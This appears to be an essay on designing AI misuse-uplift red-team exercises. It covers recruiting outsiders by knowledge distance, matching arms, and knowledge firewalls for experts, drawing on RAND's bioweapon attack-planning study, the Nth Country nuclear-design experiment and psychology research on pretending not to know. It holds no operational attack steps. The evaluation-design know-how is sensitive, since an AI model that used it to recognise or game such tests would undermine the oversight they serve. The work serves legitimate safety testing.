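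Harvard Business Review describes another habit, pasting in the AI's suggestions unchanged. A pasted draft should score what the AI would have scored alone, and a badly edited one should score less. The experiment had no AI-alone arm, which would have shown how much of the technology specialists' shortfall came from their own edits. Zhang and colleagues did test AI alone, and it often outscored the novices who were using it. If bad editing is the main problem, a better model could help distant outsiders a great deal, as long as they don't change its work. Candelon and Bojinov expect the limit to move as AI improves, and the researchers designed this experiment in 2024.

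The sample was also very small, as the publication Charter points out, and the 12 web analysts were split between working with AI and without it. The researchers could randomise access to AI but not people's occupations, so the technology specialists may have differed from the marketing specialists in more than knowledge. Some technology specialists preferred plain writing, which the graders did not reward. Taste matters less with a simulated plant, because the result depends on whether the process responds as the team intended.

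People with AI also wrote their articles in 22 minutes on average, compared with 87 minutes for people without it. Perhaps the technology specialists would have noticed some of their mistakes if they had used the time they saved to check their work. A real attacker with weeks to spare might do so.

### Choosing participants by knowledge distance

Even with those reservations, the experiment gives organisers good reason not to treat outsiders as interchangeable. Suppose AI adds 35 points on the simulated plant for network specialists who have worked near industrial equipment, and 15 points for those who have not. If the pool contains equal numbers of both, the average uplift is 25 points. If three quarters have worked near the equipment, it is 30 points with the same model. An organiser who didn't record people's backgrounds would not know why the result changed.

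Organisers should therefore decide how close to the missing field their attacker is likely to be, and recruit most participants at that distance. Three bands of distance are probably enough, and a panel of process engineers could use work histories to sort applicants into them. If the attacker's background is uncertain, recruiting from two bands and reporting their results separately is better than averaging over both.

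Exercises that end with a written attack plan may test AI where knowledge distance matters least. Such a plan resembles the IG outline more than the article, because the plan and the outline both describe what somebody would do without requiring anyone to do it. A team of web developers could produce a convincing plan for the plant and then fail as soon as the equipment behaved unexpectedly. Organisers who recruit distant outsiders should have them carry out the plan on the simulator. Otherwise, the exercise may understate how hard the missing field is to replace.

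### Matching the teams on everything else

General ability is the most obvious thing to match. Hong and colleagues measured nonverbal reasoning, the ability to work out patterns and relationships without words. Among participants who had only the internet, those with higher scores were more likely to succeed at a task that involved keeping cells alive (odds ratio 1.95). The odds ratio was similar among participants with AI (1.84), though not statistically significant, so reasoning ability did not seem to change how much AI helped. But if the better reasoners end up in the AI arm by chance, their higher success rate will look like uplift.

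The argument for matching on AI skill rests mainly on Anand and Idan's experiment. Students who studied with ChatGPT averaged 0.56 on the final exam, compared with 0.48 for those who used other resources. Skill in using AI predicted who gained more from ChatGPT, while grades and prior knowledge did not. Anand and Idan define AI skill as the ability to write clear prompts, check the answers and refine them.

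This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The students were learning about language models, so skill in using one overlaps with the subject of the exam. The paper also describes the measure of that skill inconsistently, first as the students' own rating and later as something the researchers inferred from behaviour. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that previous experience with AI changed how much people benefited from it. Matching on AI skill is still worthwhile because it takes little effort, but the example of the technology specialists at IG suggests that such skill can't be relied on to make up for a missing field.

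Organisers can measure applicants' AI skill by having them use AI to answer questions about a third subject, such as tax law. The organisers choose questions that the model sometimes gets wrong and count how many of its errors each applicant catches.

Training can narrow the differences that remain. Most of the experts interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* believed that participants in safety tests should receive AI training or already know the tools. According to the standard, training only the AI arm may also teach that arm about the subject, which would exaggerate the uplift. Hong and colleagues avoided this by giving everyone the same four-hour course before assigning them to arms. Participants still used AI differently, and some hardly used it in eight weeks. Hong and colleagues suggest that future studies could include stronger and more frequent training. For the plant, the course should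 use only examples unrelated to process engineering.

After the training, organisers can rank the network specialists by reasoning score. They randomly assign one of the top four to each of the four arms, then do the same with each following group of four, so that every arm has a similar mix of stronger and weaker people. If AI skill varies a lot, they can first divide the list into people with high and low skill.

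The last step is to replace the expert. For example, each team in the plant exercise might have two network specialists and a third member, who is a process engineer in a full team and someone who has passed the screen in a stripped team. The replacement should be similar to the engineers in reasoning ability, AI skill and years of work experience. They should also take over the engineer's responsibility for questions about the process, so that both kinds of team divide the work in the same way. Organisers who can't decide whether the replacement should be another network specialist or someone from neither field could use each in half of the stripped teams and compare the scores.

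A well-matched group can still lose members during the exercise. In Anand and Idan's experiment, 20 students without AI dropped out before the final exam, compared with 9 who had it. Those who finish may not be typical of those who started. Losing one person also removes a third of a three-person team, so organisers need reserves who have gone through the same screening. Equal pay and a bonus for finishing may help keep people in the no-AI teams.

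### RAND's attack-planning study

RAND's 2024 study shows how hard it is to interpret results when teams differ in several ways at once. It involved 45 researchers from RAND and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, who could each spend up to 80 hours on the exercise.

Mouton and colleagues found no detectable effect of AI in the 12 main three-person cells, which were roughly full teams. Cells with AI scored 0.22 points lower than internet-only cells (p = 0.64). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. Cells with one model scored 0.12 points higher than internet-only cells, and cells with the other scored 0.56 points lower, but neither difference was significant.

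The chat logs and debriefings help explain why the models added so little. The first model refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to ordinary searches. The second answered more, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. Both models are now more than three years old, and RAND has since published a very different assessment, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025).

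The three extra cells, all of which had AI, are more relevant to recruitment. The table shows their scores alongside those of the main cells on the same scenario.

| Cells | Experience they lacked | Internet only | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | None, by design | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| Crimson | Biology and AI | No cell | 2.12 | 1.25 |
| Black | Biology and operations | No cell | No cell | 5.24 |

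The two crimson plans ranked lowest and third-lowest of all 15, and the black plan ranked highest. The study doesn't support the claim that AI can't make up for a lack of biology knowledge when its users aren't good with AI, or the claim that it can make up for almost anything when they are.

The study cannot provide an uplift figure for the crimson or black cells because neither has a no-AI baseline. The scores do set a loose upper limit for the crimson cells, if the single internet-only cell is used as a stand-in for the full team. The two crimson plans averaged 1.69 on a scale that starts at 1. If the same people would have scored 1 without AI, then AI added 0.69 points and closed 27% of the gap to 3.57. The results are also compatible with AI adding nothing, if they would have scored 1.69 anyway, or lowering their score, if they would have scored 2.5.

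The crimson cells each lacked two kinds of experience, so they may have done badly because they knew no biology or because they didn't know how to get useful answers from a model. Comparing them with the black cell does not show which, because the black cell consisted of different people, with more AI experience but less operational experience.

The black cell's score is not fully comparable either. Mouton and colleagues added this cell after seeing the main cells struggle to get useful help from the models. Because it started and finished later, its plan was not part of the formal discussion that lowered the other cells' scores.

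AI also seems to have contributed little to the black cell's success. The cell got its biology mainly from the academic literature and did not rely on the model for its central tactics. The same three people might have scored about as well with only the internet, in which case AI provided almost no uplift for the best plan in the study.

Screening for biology experience would not have revealed that these three people were unusually good at learning from technical papers. A reasoning test might have detected some of this ability, but giving every applicant a difficult paper from an unrelated field and asking questions about it an hour later would measure it more directly. Organisers could then spread the best readers evenly across the arms.

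A modern version of the study could remove one kind of expertise at a time. Every stripped cell would have people with operational and AI experience, but someone from another field would replace the biologist. Half of these cells would work without AI.

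## Restricting what experts may see and use

Organisers who already have process engineers, or who can't find enough people to screen, may prefer a knowledge firewall. They should set all its rules before the exercise starts, because a rule added halfway through will probably help one team more than another.

### Building the firewall

The organisers start with a written profile of the attacker. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) suggests describing attackers by six attributes: skill with AI, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Prior knowledge has five levels, from "uninformed" to "authoritative", and includes both tacit knowledge and explicit knowledge, which people can write down. Zhang suggests settling all this in advance because two organisations that assume different attackers each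 measure from "a different zero", even though they can seem to be measuring the same risk.

A project that spans two fields needs a prior-knowledge entry for each, but Zhang's table has only one. In the plant example, the attackers would rate near the top for networks and near the bottom for process engineering. The second-lowest level, "aware", describes someone who knows the concepts and can follow a protocol. That is too vague for a firewall, because the engineers would have to guess which concepts they were allowed to use.

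The sample profile in *STREAM (ChemBio)* is more definite, describing a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate degree in a scientific or technical subject. Gupta and colleagues set a minimum level of training as well as a maximum. Their participants for the chemical scenarios had completed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject but had not majored or minored in it. A minimum is useful in a firewall too, because an engineer anxious not to cheat may act more ignorant than any real network specialist.

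Gupta and colleagues also gave participants a persona with a life history, a path to radicalisation and a set of motives. This may help people to think like the attacker, but it doesn't determine which facts an engineer may use. The organisers can decide that by questioning the same kind of outside group they would use to calibrate a screening test. For example, if 26 out of 30 network specialists know what a control-room alarm is for, but only two know how engineers choose the level that sets it off, the engineers may use the first fact but not the second.

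The organisers then put together an information pack, a fixed set of documents that every team receives at the start. It might contain a description of the plant, manuals that an intruder could download, and the basic process facts that most network specialists know. A network specialist should choose the manuals, because a process engineer who picked the five most useful out of several hundred would pass on expertise through that choice, much as the roadmap of topics did for beginners in Anand and Idan's experiment.

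The engineers also work away from their own offices, without their notes, and don't discuss the task with colleagues. Their expertise can still affect the result through internet searches and questions to the AI. An engineer knows the right technical terms to search for, and a well-aimed question can draw out an answer that a network specialist would never have reached. The simplest remedy is to have only the network specialists type searches and prompts, in their own words.

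All requests to the exercise staff go through one person, in writing, and the staff need rules for answering them. European banks already use such rules when they hire testers to attack their systems. When testers get stuck, including because they don't know enough about the bank's business, the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) allows the bank to give them a "leg-up", which is access or information that lets the test continue. The test plan lists the possible leg-ups in advance, with the person who grants each one and the deadline. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), the authority overseeing the test must agree to a leg-up, and the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) requires the final report to list any the testers received.

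A bank gives testers leg-ups so that the test can reach its later stages. In an uplift exercise, the organisers want to study the team's lack of process knowledge, and a leg-up in that field would hide it. If a team can't get past a step, the staff should record the team's score before helping. They can then give it the same help as every other team that got stuck there, and report anything it achieves afterwards separately.

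For the plant, the rules on what engineers may use could look like this.

| What the engineer wants to use | Ruling |
|---|---|
| A fact from the information pack | Yes |
| A fact that a network specialist on the team found in a public source | Yes, with the source |
| A claim from the AI | Yes, whether or not it is right |
| The result of a trial on the simulated plant | Yes |
| A fact the engineer knows only from work | No |
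| A feeling that the AI is wrong | No, unless a network specialist has the same doubt |

The last rule will sometimes make engineers carry out advice that they know is bad. Network specialists working alone would have followed it too.

Finally, each team keeps a log that names the source of every decision about the process, such as the pack, an answer from the AI or a guess. The log should also record any AI advice the team rejected and why, because an engineer who quietly steers colleagues away from a mistake leaves no other trace. Statistical tests for leaks use these entries, but the accuracy of the entries depends on how well people understand their own thinking. An engineer can have an idea first and find a public source for it later, and the entry will look proper. Screen recordings help a little, since they show whether the engineer opened the document before or after suggesting the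 idea.

### The Nth Country Experiment

The fullest precedent for these rules is the Nth Country Experiment, which a nuclear weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, ran from 1964 to 1967. Four countries had tested nuclear weapons by the spring of 1964, and American officials worried about which country would be next, the "Nth" country. According to *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), the aim was to find out whether a few capable physicists unfamiliar with nuclear weapons could produce a credible design from unclassified sources.

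David Dobson and David Pipkorn began in May 1964, and Robert Selden joined them in March 1965. All three had recently finished doctorates in other areas of physics (Selden's was on liquid helium). Like a stripped team, they lacked expertise in the crucial field. But they worked at a laboratory full of people who had it, so Livermore needed a firewall as well. The laboratory didn't advertise what it was looking for. Before his interview, Selden tried to recall everything he knew about nuclear physics. He found it strange that the interviewer was unconcerned by how little that was, and he didn't understand why until he arrived.

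The operating rules fitted on about a page. The main ones were:

- The physicists could use any unclassified source, as long as they could identify it afterwards.
- They had to avoid classified information conscientiously.
- All communication about the substance of the work had to be in writing.
- Requests for computing or other technical help went to a committee, and each had to specify the result they wanted.
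- They could assume that somebody else would solve the problems of procurement and manufacture.

A. J. Hudgins was the participants' only contact, while Frank coordinated their written technical questions. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) explains that the laboratory insisted on written communication to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". Its staff also never volunteered information. Frank compared them to a New Englander who, asked by a tourist whether a road goes to Boston, says yes without mentioning that the tourist is heading the wrong way.

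Such strictness makes sense because knowing what to ask is part of expertise. The physicists felt that finding the right questions was a major part of the problem. AI systems often tell people what they should have asked, which may be one of the main ways they help outsiders. If exercise staff did the same for teams without AI, the exercise would underestimate the uplift.

The physicists could also request tests by describing an experiment in writing, and weapons designers whose names they didn't know worked out what would have happened and sent back the result, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026). The final design went through one of these hypothetical tests in April 1967. A real country could have learned the same things by running its own tests, so the answers were fair as long as they contained only the outcome. A simulated plant is better than a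 person at providing such results, because its output doesn't depend on what the staff think of the team's idea.

The laboratory expected the experiment to take a year, but it took nearly three. Most of the work was part-time, so the total effort was only about three person-years. The final report alone took half a person-year, and Dobson and colleagues say that the report and other documentation took almost half of the total effort. Organisers who want a log of every decision should allow time for writing it.

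It is hard to tell how well the physicists did because the government has blacked out most of the evaluation in the summary report, as Wellerstein (2012) points out in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*. In what remains, two Livermore physicists call the designers' confidence in their predictions unwarranted. Livermore called the outcome successful, and Dobson recalled decades later that Frank told them their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang". The 1969 report, which became public later, also describes the experiment as a success, but the supporting details are still secret.

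Even a clear success would be hard to generalise from, because there was only one team, with no full team for comparison, and its members were unusually able. The National Security Archive (2025) reports that they were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and that Frank doubted whether just any three physicists could have done it. They also chose the harder of two basic approaches, partly because it was more challenging "and hence appealing". The Livermore reviewers remarked that a real government might have cared more about quick results. Process engineers may likewise be drawn to an elegant attack when a crude one would work.

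### The leaks they recorded

Before the hypothetical test, Dobson and Selden wrote down every possible leak they could remember. They listed the buildings they had entered, down to the glass shop and the sheet metal shop. They also recorded what they had known beforehand, including that Dobson's wife had once been a chemistry technician at the laboratory.

Several entries concern open days, when employees and their families could look around. The physicists saw machines and test sites but believed they had learned nothing useful. They also went to a family lecture on the weapons programme, where the speaker said he would try not to help any Nth country that might be listening. Seeing a warhead still made them curious about how anyone could design one.

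Colleagues were harder to avoid. One assumed that Dobson was about to learn how the weapons worked and began telling him something surprising about them, but Dobson cut him off and left. Selden once heard someone drawing on a blackboard in the next office, heard the word "detonation", and decided to leave. He later explained the experiment to the man at the blackboard and learned that staying would probably have disqualified Selden.

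Trying to stop a leak can itself reveal information. In autumn 1965, a secretary rushed to collect notices for a seminar that had gone out before anyone declassified them. The physicists hadn't been paying attention to the seminar, but the commotion showed them that its subject mattered to the laboratory. Exercise staff could make the same mistake by suddenly withdrawing a document from the information pack.

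Dobson noticed that none of the remarks he recorded would have counted as a leak if they had come from an outsider who knew nothing about weapons. They meant something only because he knew the speaker was knowledgeable about weapons. Selden made a similar point about an odd paperweight on a colleague's desk, which they probably wouldn't have wondered about anywhere else. This is a good reason not to use a process engineer as the contact person, since the team could read meaning into even a slow reply from one.

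The physicists also had the advantage of knowing that a bomb could be built, which the scientists of the 1940s had not known for certain. This knowledge wasn't a leak, because any real Nth country would have had it too. In an AI exercise, however, participants may reasonably guess that the organisers wouldn't set an impossible task, and so persist where a real attacker would give up. Giving every arm the same warning that some tasks may have no solution would reduce this effect.

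The list is candid, but it contains only what the two men noticed and remembered. They also had an interest in judging most of it harmless, because it might have discredited their own work.

### What the restrictions cost

Frank thought that the physicists lacked something vital because they could not explain and defend their ideas to equally talented colleagues with different backgrounds. A real national programme would have had such colleagues. The laboratory knew that isolation might hold the physicists back, but accepted that risk to prevent leaks.

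Writing everything down was also slow. The physicists spent a lot of time wording requests and interpreting the answers, and some misunderstanding was inevitable. In the first year and a half, they were very aware of how little they knew and didn't want to look foolish, so they put off some questions and never asked others. Later, they spent a lot of time explaining what they already understood to get a suitable reply. They once skipped a request to finish sooner, but then spent more time checking their own estimates than they had saved.

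In an AI exercise, this waiting and embarrassment could distort the comparison. A team with AI can ask a foolish question in private and get an answer in seconds. A team without it may have to write to the exercise staff and wait until the next day, or keep quiet. The measured uplift would then include relief from the firewall, which no real attacker would need. For instance, if waiting and embarrassment lowered the score on the plant by 8 points for the team without AI but by only 2 for the team with AI, the firewall alone would add 6 points to the uplift.

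If both arms have ordinary search tools, teams should rarely need the staff. When they do, the contact person can remove names from requests before passing them on and answer within a fixed time, perhaps an hour. Team members should also be free to talk to one another. The Livermore physicists mostly worked separately early on and duplicated some work as a result.

### Clean rooms and staged disclosure

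At Livermore, the firewall mostly had to hold back knowledge that other people had. The process engineers already have the knowledge themselves, which is a harder problem. Software companies can avoid this problem by using a clean room, which Digital Law Online's *New Software from Old* explains as a way to copy what a program does without infringing its copyright. One team studies the original program and writes a specification of what it does. A lawyer usually checks that the specification contains none of the protected code. Another team, which has never seen the original, then writes a new program from the specification. Companies used this method to make computers compatible with the IBM PC.

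The separation guards against honest mistakes as well as cheating. Digital Law Online gives the example of George Harrison, whose song "My Sweet Lord" infringed the copyright of one he had heard years earlier, although he could have copied it unconsciously. An engineer who tries not to use process knowledge could also use it unconsciously. By clean-room standards, engineers should write the information pack and never join the team that uses it, which would turn the firewall exercise into a stripped-team exercise.

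Organisers can still borrow the independent check. Someone who is neither an engineer on the exercise nor a member of a team should compare the pack with the attacker profile and remove anything that goes beyond it. Copyright law also offers a sensible standard for judging similar results. A US appeals court suggested that a clean-room program doesn't infringe if the parts that resemble the original are dictated by function. Likewise, a good decision about the plant isn't evidence of a leak if it follows directly from the information pack.

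It is hard to prove that nothing leaked. In a mailing-list discussion about whether volunteers could use a clean room, Massey (1999, *Intel holding back information*) asked how anyone could prove that the clean team had never looked at the other team's messages. Companies can at least control offices and computers, and so can exercise organisers, but monitoring cannot show that an engineer didn't remember something.

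Forensic laboratories cannot do without the expert, so they control what the expert sees and when. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) describes an early study in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own previous judgements after coming to believe that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Some laboratories now withhold information irrelevant to the examiner's task.

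Examiners need some of the information that could bias them, so a procedure called linear sequential unmasking releases it in stages. A handwriting expert, for example, studies the questioned document before seeing the suspect's handwriting. According to *Biased and Biasing* (2025), the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on this kind of order partly because it had wrongly matched the fingerprint of Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, to one from the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Investigators had found circular reasoning in that case. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (2024) describes an expanded version of the procedure, which starts with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information.

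Critics of withholding argue that context makes forensic decisions more accurate. But *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (2023) reports an analysis in which irrelevant information lowers examiners' threshold for declaring a match and can markedly raise the risk of convicting an innocent person. Organisers of an uplift exercise don't have to take a side, since they bar the engineers from using their background knowledge precisely because it would improve the team's decisions.

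Staging can't remove what the engineers learned ten years ago, but it can limit when they influence the team. If the AI recommends a change to the process, for example, the network specialists first write down whether they would follow the advice and why. The engineers see the advice only after that, and the team can change the written answer only if a permitted source or a simulator trial gives them a reason to. The record therefore shows what people without the missing field would have done, even if the engineers later reveal something they know. The drawback is that the engineers contribute less and less, and eventually there may be little reason to have them on the team.

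### Choosing a fact the experts have not met

Organisers can avoid much of this secrecy by testing experts on something they don't yet know. Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, used a forthcoming report on a newly described biological hazard. Twelve people with graduate training in biology, none of whom knew about the report, had an hour to predict the hazard's consequences. Ten, chosen at random, used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and web search, and the other two used web search alone.

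The scores, out of 100, measured how closely each answer matched the report.

| Who or what produced the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude and web search (average of 10) | 28.5 |
| Biologists with web search only (average of 2) | 43.5 |
| An old magazine article on a related subject | 36 |
| Esvelt with the same Claude model | 80 |
| Esvelt with a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 |

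The difference between the two groups of biologists was not statistically significant, and a control group of two was too small to show much either way. Claude also did the grading, so any error it made about the subject might have affected both the advice and the marks. Esvelt presents the work as a case study, and the models date from 2024.

The score of 80 is the most useful result for anyone planning a firewall. Esvelt, who had helped write the report, tried not to reveal its findings when questioning Claude, but still scored more than 50 points above the average for biologists who didn't know them. The biologists mostly accepted Claude's first claims, while Esvelt kept asking Claude to give examples and reconsider, whether or not the claims were right. Esvelt thinks avoiding irrelevant tangents almost certainly helped, and could not rule out having leaked something important. The comparison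 isn't exact, because Esvelt submitted Claude's own summary after 15 minutes. But it suggests that an expert can raise a team's score just by knowing which answers to question, so engineers behind a firewall shouldn't write the prompts.

Once the report came out, biologists could read it and AI companies could train on it, so the fact would no longer be unfamiliar and the test would not work in the same way. Esvelt also expects it to be hard to find experts with suitable private knowledge for each new model and to keep that knowledge secure during testing.

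For the plant, the organisers could create an unfamiliar fact by adding an invented piece of equipment to the simulator. No engineer would have worked with it and no AI would have read about it, so the exercise would test how well the AI reasons about something new. But engineers, unlike network specialists, would still know how to investigate a strange machine, which readings to distrust and when to stop.

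## Whether experts can set aside what they know

A knowledge firewall works only if the process engineers can act as if they had never been trained. Psychologists have studied simpler versions of this ability for about fifty years, with mixed results. In one recent experiment, people imitated their own ignorance surprisingly well, but in older ones they struggled to ignore something they had just read.

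### Facts and tacit knowledge

Suppose an engineer knows that the alarm on a certain tank sounds when the tank is 80% full. A firewall can handle a fact like this fairly well because the organisers can ban it, the engineer can recognise it and keep quiet, and anyone who reads the team's log can ask where it came from if it appears there.

Tacit knowledge is harder for the organisers to ban than specific facts, because it is harder to define. For example, an engineer might study one odd reading for a few seconds longer than the others, and the network specialists might notice. Nobody has passed on a fact, but the team now knows where to look. Experienced fire commanders show the same kind of skill when they recognise, from having seen many other fires, the signs that a house is likely to collapse. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe experts as quick to recognise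 which cues matter, at least within their own field.

Knowing what to ask next is even harder to set aside. An engineer who avoids the best question still has to ask another, and will probably choose it with the best one in mind. An engineer may also skip a check that would find nothing, which saves the team the hour a network specialist might have spent on it, and the log contains no entry to show why.

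The rule against acting on a feeling that the AI is wrong covers only the feelings that engineers notice. Organisers can't enforce a ban on knowledge they can't write down, so they can roughly estimate how much a firewall will miss by trying to list everything the engineers must not use, in sentences that a stranger could match to entries in the log.

### Playing a game with the answer in view

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, in which Mazor, Firestone and Phillips (2026) asked 1,001 adults to play a game online while pretending not to know the answer. About half played Battleship, searching for three ships on a 25-square grid. The rest played Hangman, guessing the letters of a hidden word from its length and category.

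Each person played five games normally and five with the answer on the screen throughout, in random order. For the games with the answer shown, players were told they would earn a bonus for playing like someone who didn't have it.

| Measure | Real play | Pretending |
|---|---|---|
| Battleship: guesses per game | 16.05 | 15.83 |
| Hangman: wrong letters per game | 1.94 | 2.80 |
| Battleship: spread of misses across a player's games (standard deviation) | 2.60 | 1.61 |
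| Hangman: spread of misses across a player's games (standard deviation) | 2.65 | 1.53 |

The Battleship averages are almost the same, and the difference could easily be due to chance. They include 20 pretenders who found all the ships without a miss. The researchers had planned in advance to exclude such players from the later analyses, and without them pretenders averaged 16.11 guesses, against 15.94 in real play. Some of the 20 may have ignored the instructions, which paid professionals are less likely to do. But if one engineer in 25 did so, a ten-engineer exercise would have about a one-in-three chance of including at least one.

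People who pretended not to know the word in Hangman overdid their ignorance, making 44% more wrong guesses than real players. They still had a good sense of which words should be difficult, since the words that took real players more guesses also took pretenders more (rank correlation 0.97). But they made DALAI LAMA look too easy and IOWA too hard.

The content of the pretenders' guesses was also fairly realistic. Even their misses made more sense than random guesses, given what they were pretending to know. But they checked less than real players did. In this version of Battleship, two neighbouring hits could be a whole patrol boat or part of a longer submarine. If the submarine was still hidden, real players used their next guess to check 52% of the time. Pretenders, who could see that it was only a patrol boat, checked 22% of the time. Engineers behind a firewall could similarly save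 their team time by skipping checks that someone without their knowledge would need to make.

### Acting out a stereotype of ignorance

Mazor and colleagues suggest that these differences arose because people acted out a simplified, cartoon-like idea of how they behave when they don't know something. The researchers consider this more likely than another possible explanation, that pretenders tried to keep the answer out of their minds and sometimes failed, so that it affected their play.

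Their main evidence is that the pretend games were too alike. The number of misses varied about 40% less from game to game than in real play, and pretenders also repeated similar sequences of guesses. In Hangman they tended to start with the same letter whatever the category. Each game had a different answer, so leakage should have made the games more varied.

The timing of guesses gives weaker support. Real Battleship players chose 109 milliseconds faster when they hit a ship than when they missed, and pretenders exaggerated this difference to 293 milliseconds. That could be overacting, but some of the extra speed may be leakage, because a player who can see the ship has less to decide before clicking on it. Pretenders also exaggerated the pause that follows a hit, from 182 to 236 milliseconds, which is harder to explain by leakage. Hangman pretenders did not exaggerate either pattern.

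Another possibility is that people managed to forget the answer for a while and then played normally. Mazor and colleagues can't rule this out, but they kept the answer visible, which made it hard to forget. When they asked people how they had done the task, only 32 Battleship players and 10 Hangman players mentioned suppressing the answer, and the main findings hold when these players are excluded.

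People failed most clearly at pretending not to know the answer when they had to continue a half-finished game of Hangman. The category was fruit, and the board showed an A in the second, fourth and sixth of six places. In real play, 90% of people next guessed B or N, the missing letters of BANANA. Among pretenders who knew the answer was BANANA, 78% guessed one of those letters. Among those who knew it was PAPAYA, which fits the same pattern, only 29% did, and many chose letters that appear in neither word.

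These players seem to have realised that P would look too lucky, but they did not realise that, without the answer, they would have thought of BANANA straight away. The same thing happened with a body part beginning with HA. In real play, 75% of people chose letters that fitted HAND, compared with 39% of those who knew the answer was HAIR and were pretending not to.

Mazor and colleagues suggest that people can observe how they weigh options but not how options come to mind. The rules of Battleship define every possible arrangement of ships, so someone pretending not to know the answer only has to weigh them. Hangman depends on thinking of a word, and people are poor at predicting which word they would have thought of.

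The difference between leakage and a stereotype matters less to organisers than to psychologists. The players who knew about PAPAYA changed their guesses because of knowledge they were supposed to set aside. In an uplift exercise that counts as leakage, even though it pushed them away from the answer. Similarly, an engineer who knows which valve controls the process might steer the team away from it, when network specialists would have tried it first because of its label.

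If the engineers all acted out a typical failure, they would rarely produce a lucky team, and an organisation worried about misuse wants to know how often teams get lucky. If the firewalled teams' scores also bunched together, the result would look more precise than it was.

### From one hidden word to years of training

The Battleship players had an easier task than process engineers would have. They had to set aside one fact they had just learned, and they knew exactly what it was. They had also played a practice game without the answer, so they had a recent memory of not knowing it. An engineer may have last looked at a control screen without any training twenty years ago, and has since learned a way of interpreting everything on it.

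The players also had to imitate only themselves, while engineers would have to imitate network specialists, who have their own habits and expertise. After years of working on computer systems, a specialist may look for a configuration file before looking at a pump, and an engineer would have to know that to imitate them well.

Process work also resembles Hangman more than Battleship, because nobody gives the team a complete list of things to try, and much of an outsider's difficulty is thinking of the right idea at all. Pretenders did worse in Hangman than in Battleship.

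Engineers in an exercise do have one advantage, because they sit beside real network specialists and can ask what a specialist would try next instead of having to imagine it.

### Hindsight bias

Older experiments give organisers more reason to worry. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which is called hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff gave Israeli students roughly 150-word descriptions of unfamiliar events, including a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students received only the description, while others also learned which of four outcomes had supposedly happened. Fischhoff assigned the outcomes at random, so most of these reports were false. All the students then judged how likely each outcome had been, given the description.

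English-speaking students who didn't know the result gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57.2%. Across all the events, learning an outcome raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Fischhoff then tried asking people to disregard the outcome, which is close to what a firewall asks of engineers.

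| Task for people who knew the outcome | Average effect of knowing it |
|---|---|
| Judge how likely each outcome had been | 10.8 points |
| Answer as they would have without knowing | 9.2 points |
| Guess what other students, who didn't know, had answered | 8.7 points |

Asking people to ignore the outcome removed at most about a fifth of the effect, and neither reduction was statistically significant.

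Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The description mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after some sharp defeats. Readers who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.28 for readers who didn't know the result. People who tried to ignore the outcome showed a similar shift. Fischhoff suggests that people absorb an outcome into what else they know about an event, so they don't notice that it has changed their view of the evidence.

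This may be why people pretended well in Battleship but not here. Knowing where a ship is doesn't change what the rest of the grid means, whereas knowing how a war ended can change how someone reads every sentence about it. Knowing process engineering probably has a similar effect on how someone interprets a screen full of readings.

Fischhoff's figures need some caution because attempts to replicate his work have had mixed results. FORRT's replication database entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success and two failures. In the success, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which people tried to ignore the outcome, and found a moderate effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 participants. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference in the main analysis,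 though pooling all the comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The other failure may be an earlier report of the Brazilian study, since its title and stated result are nearly identical.

Even if the bias is real, its size seems to vary a great deal, so an organiser can't correct an engineer's score by subtracting Fischhoff's 9.2 points.

### The curse of knowledge

People also find it hard to judge what somebody less informed would think, a problem known as the curse of knowledge. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) tested whether money, feedback or a market would correct it in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*. They first asked 51 business students to predict the 1980 earnings of eight companies from investment reports written at the start of that year. Other students then saw the same reports along with the actual earnings, and guessed the first group's average prediction.

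The researchers measured the bias with an index:

w = (guess − first group's average) / (actual earnings − first group's average)

An index of 0 means knowing the answer had no effect, and 1 means the student assumed everyone else knew it too. If the first group predicted $4 on average and actual earnings were $5, a guess of $4.40 would give an index of 0.4.

Students who earned a dollar for each guess within 10% of the right figure were still biased. Learning the right figure after each company didn't reduce the bias. The experiment had no unpaid group, so it can't show whether the money reduced the bias, but the money didn't eliminate it. Offering engineers a bonus for staying in character may therefore not help much.

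One of the reports shows how the bias could arise. It said that an acquisition had cut the company's 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share and would probably matter less in 1980. Earnings then rose by about 30 cents. Someone who knew this could easily assume that everybody had noticed the clue, although it stood out mainly because of what happened later.

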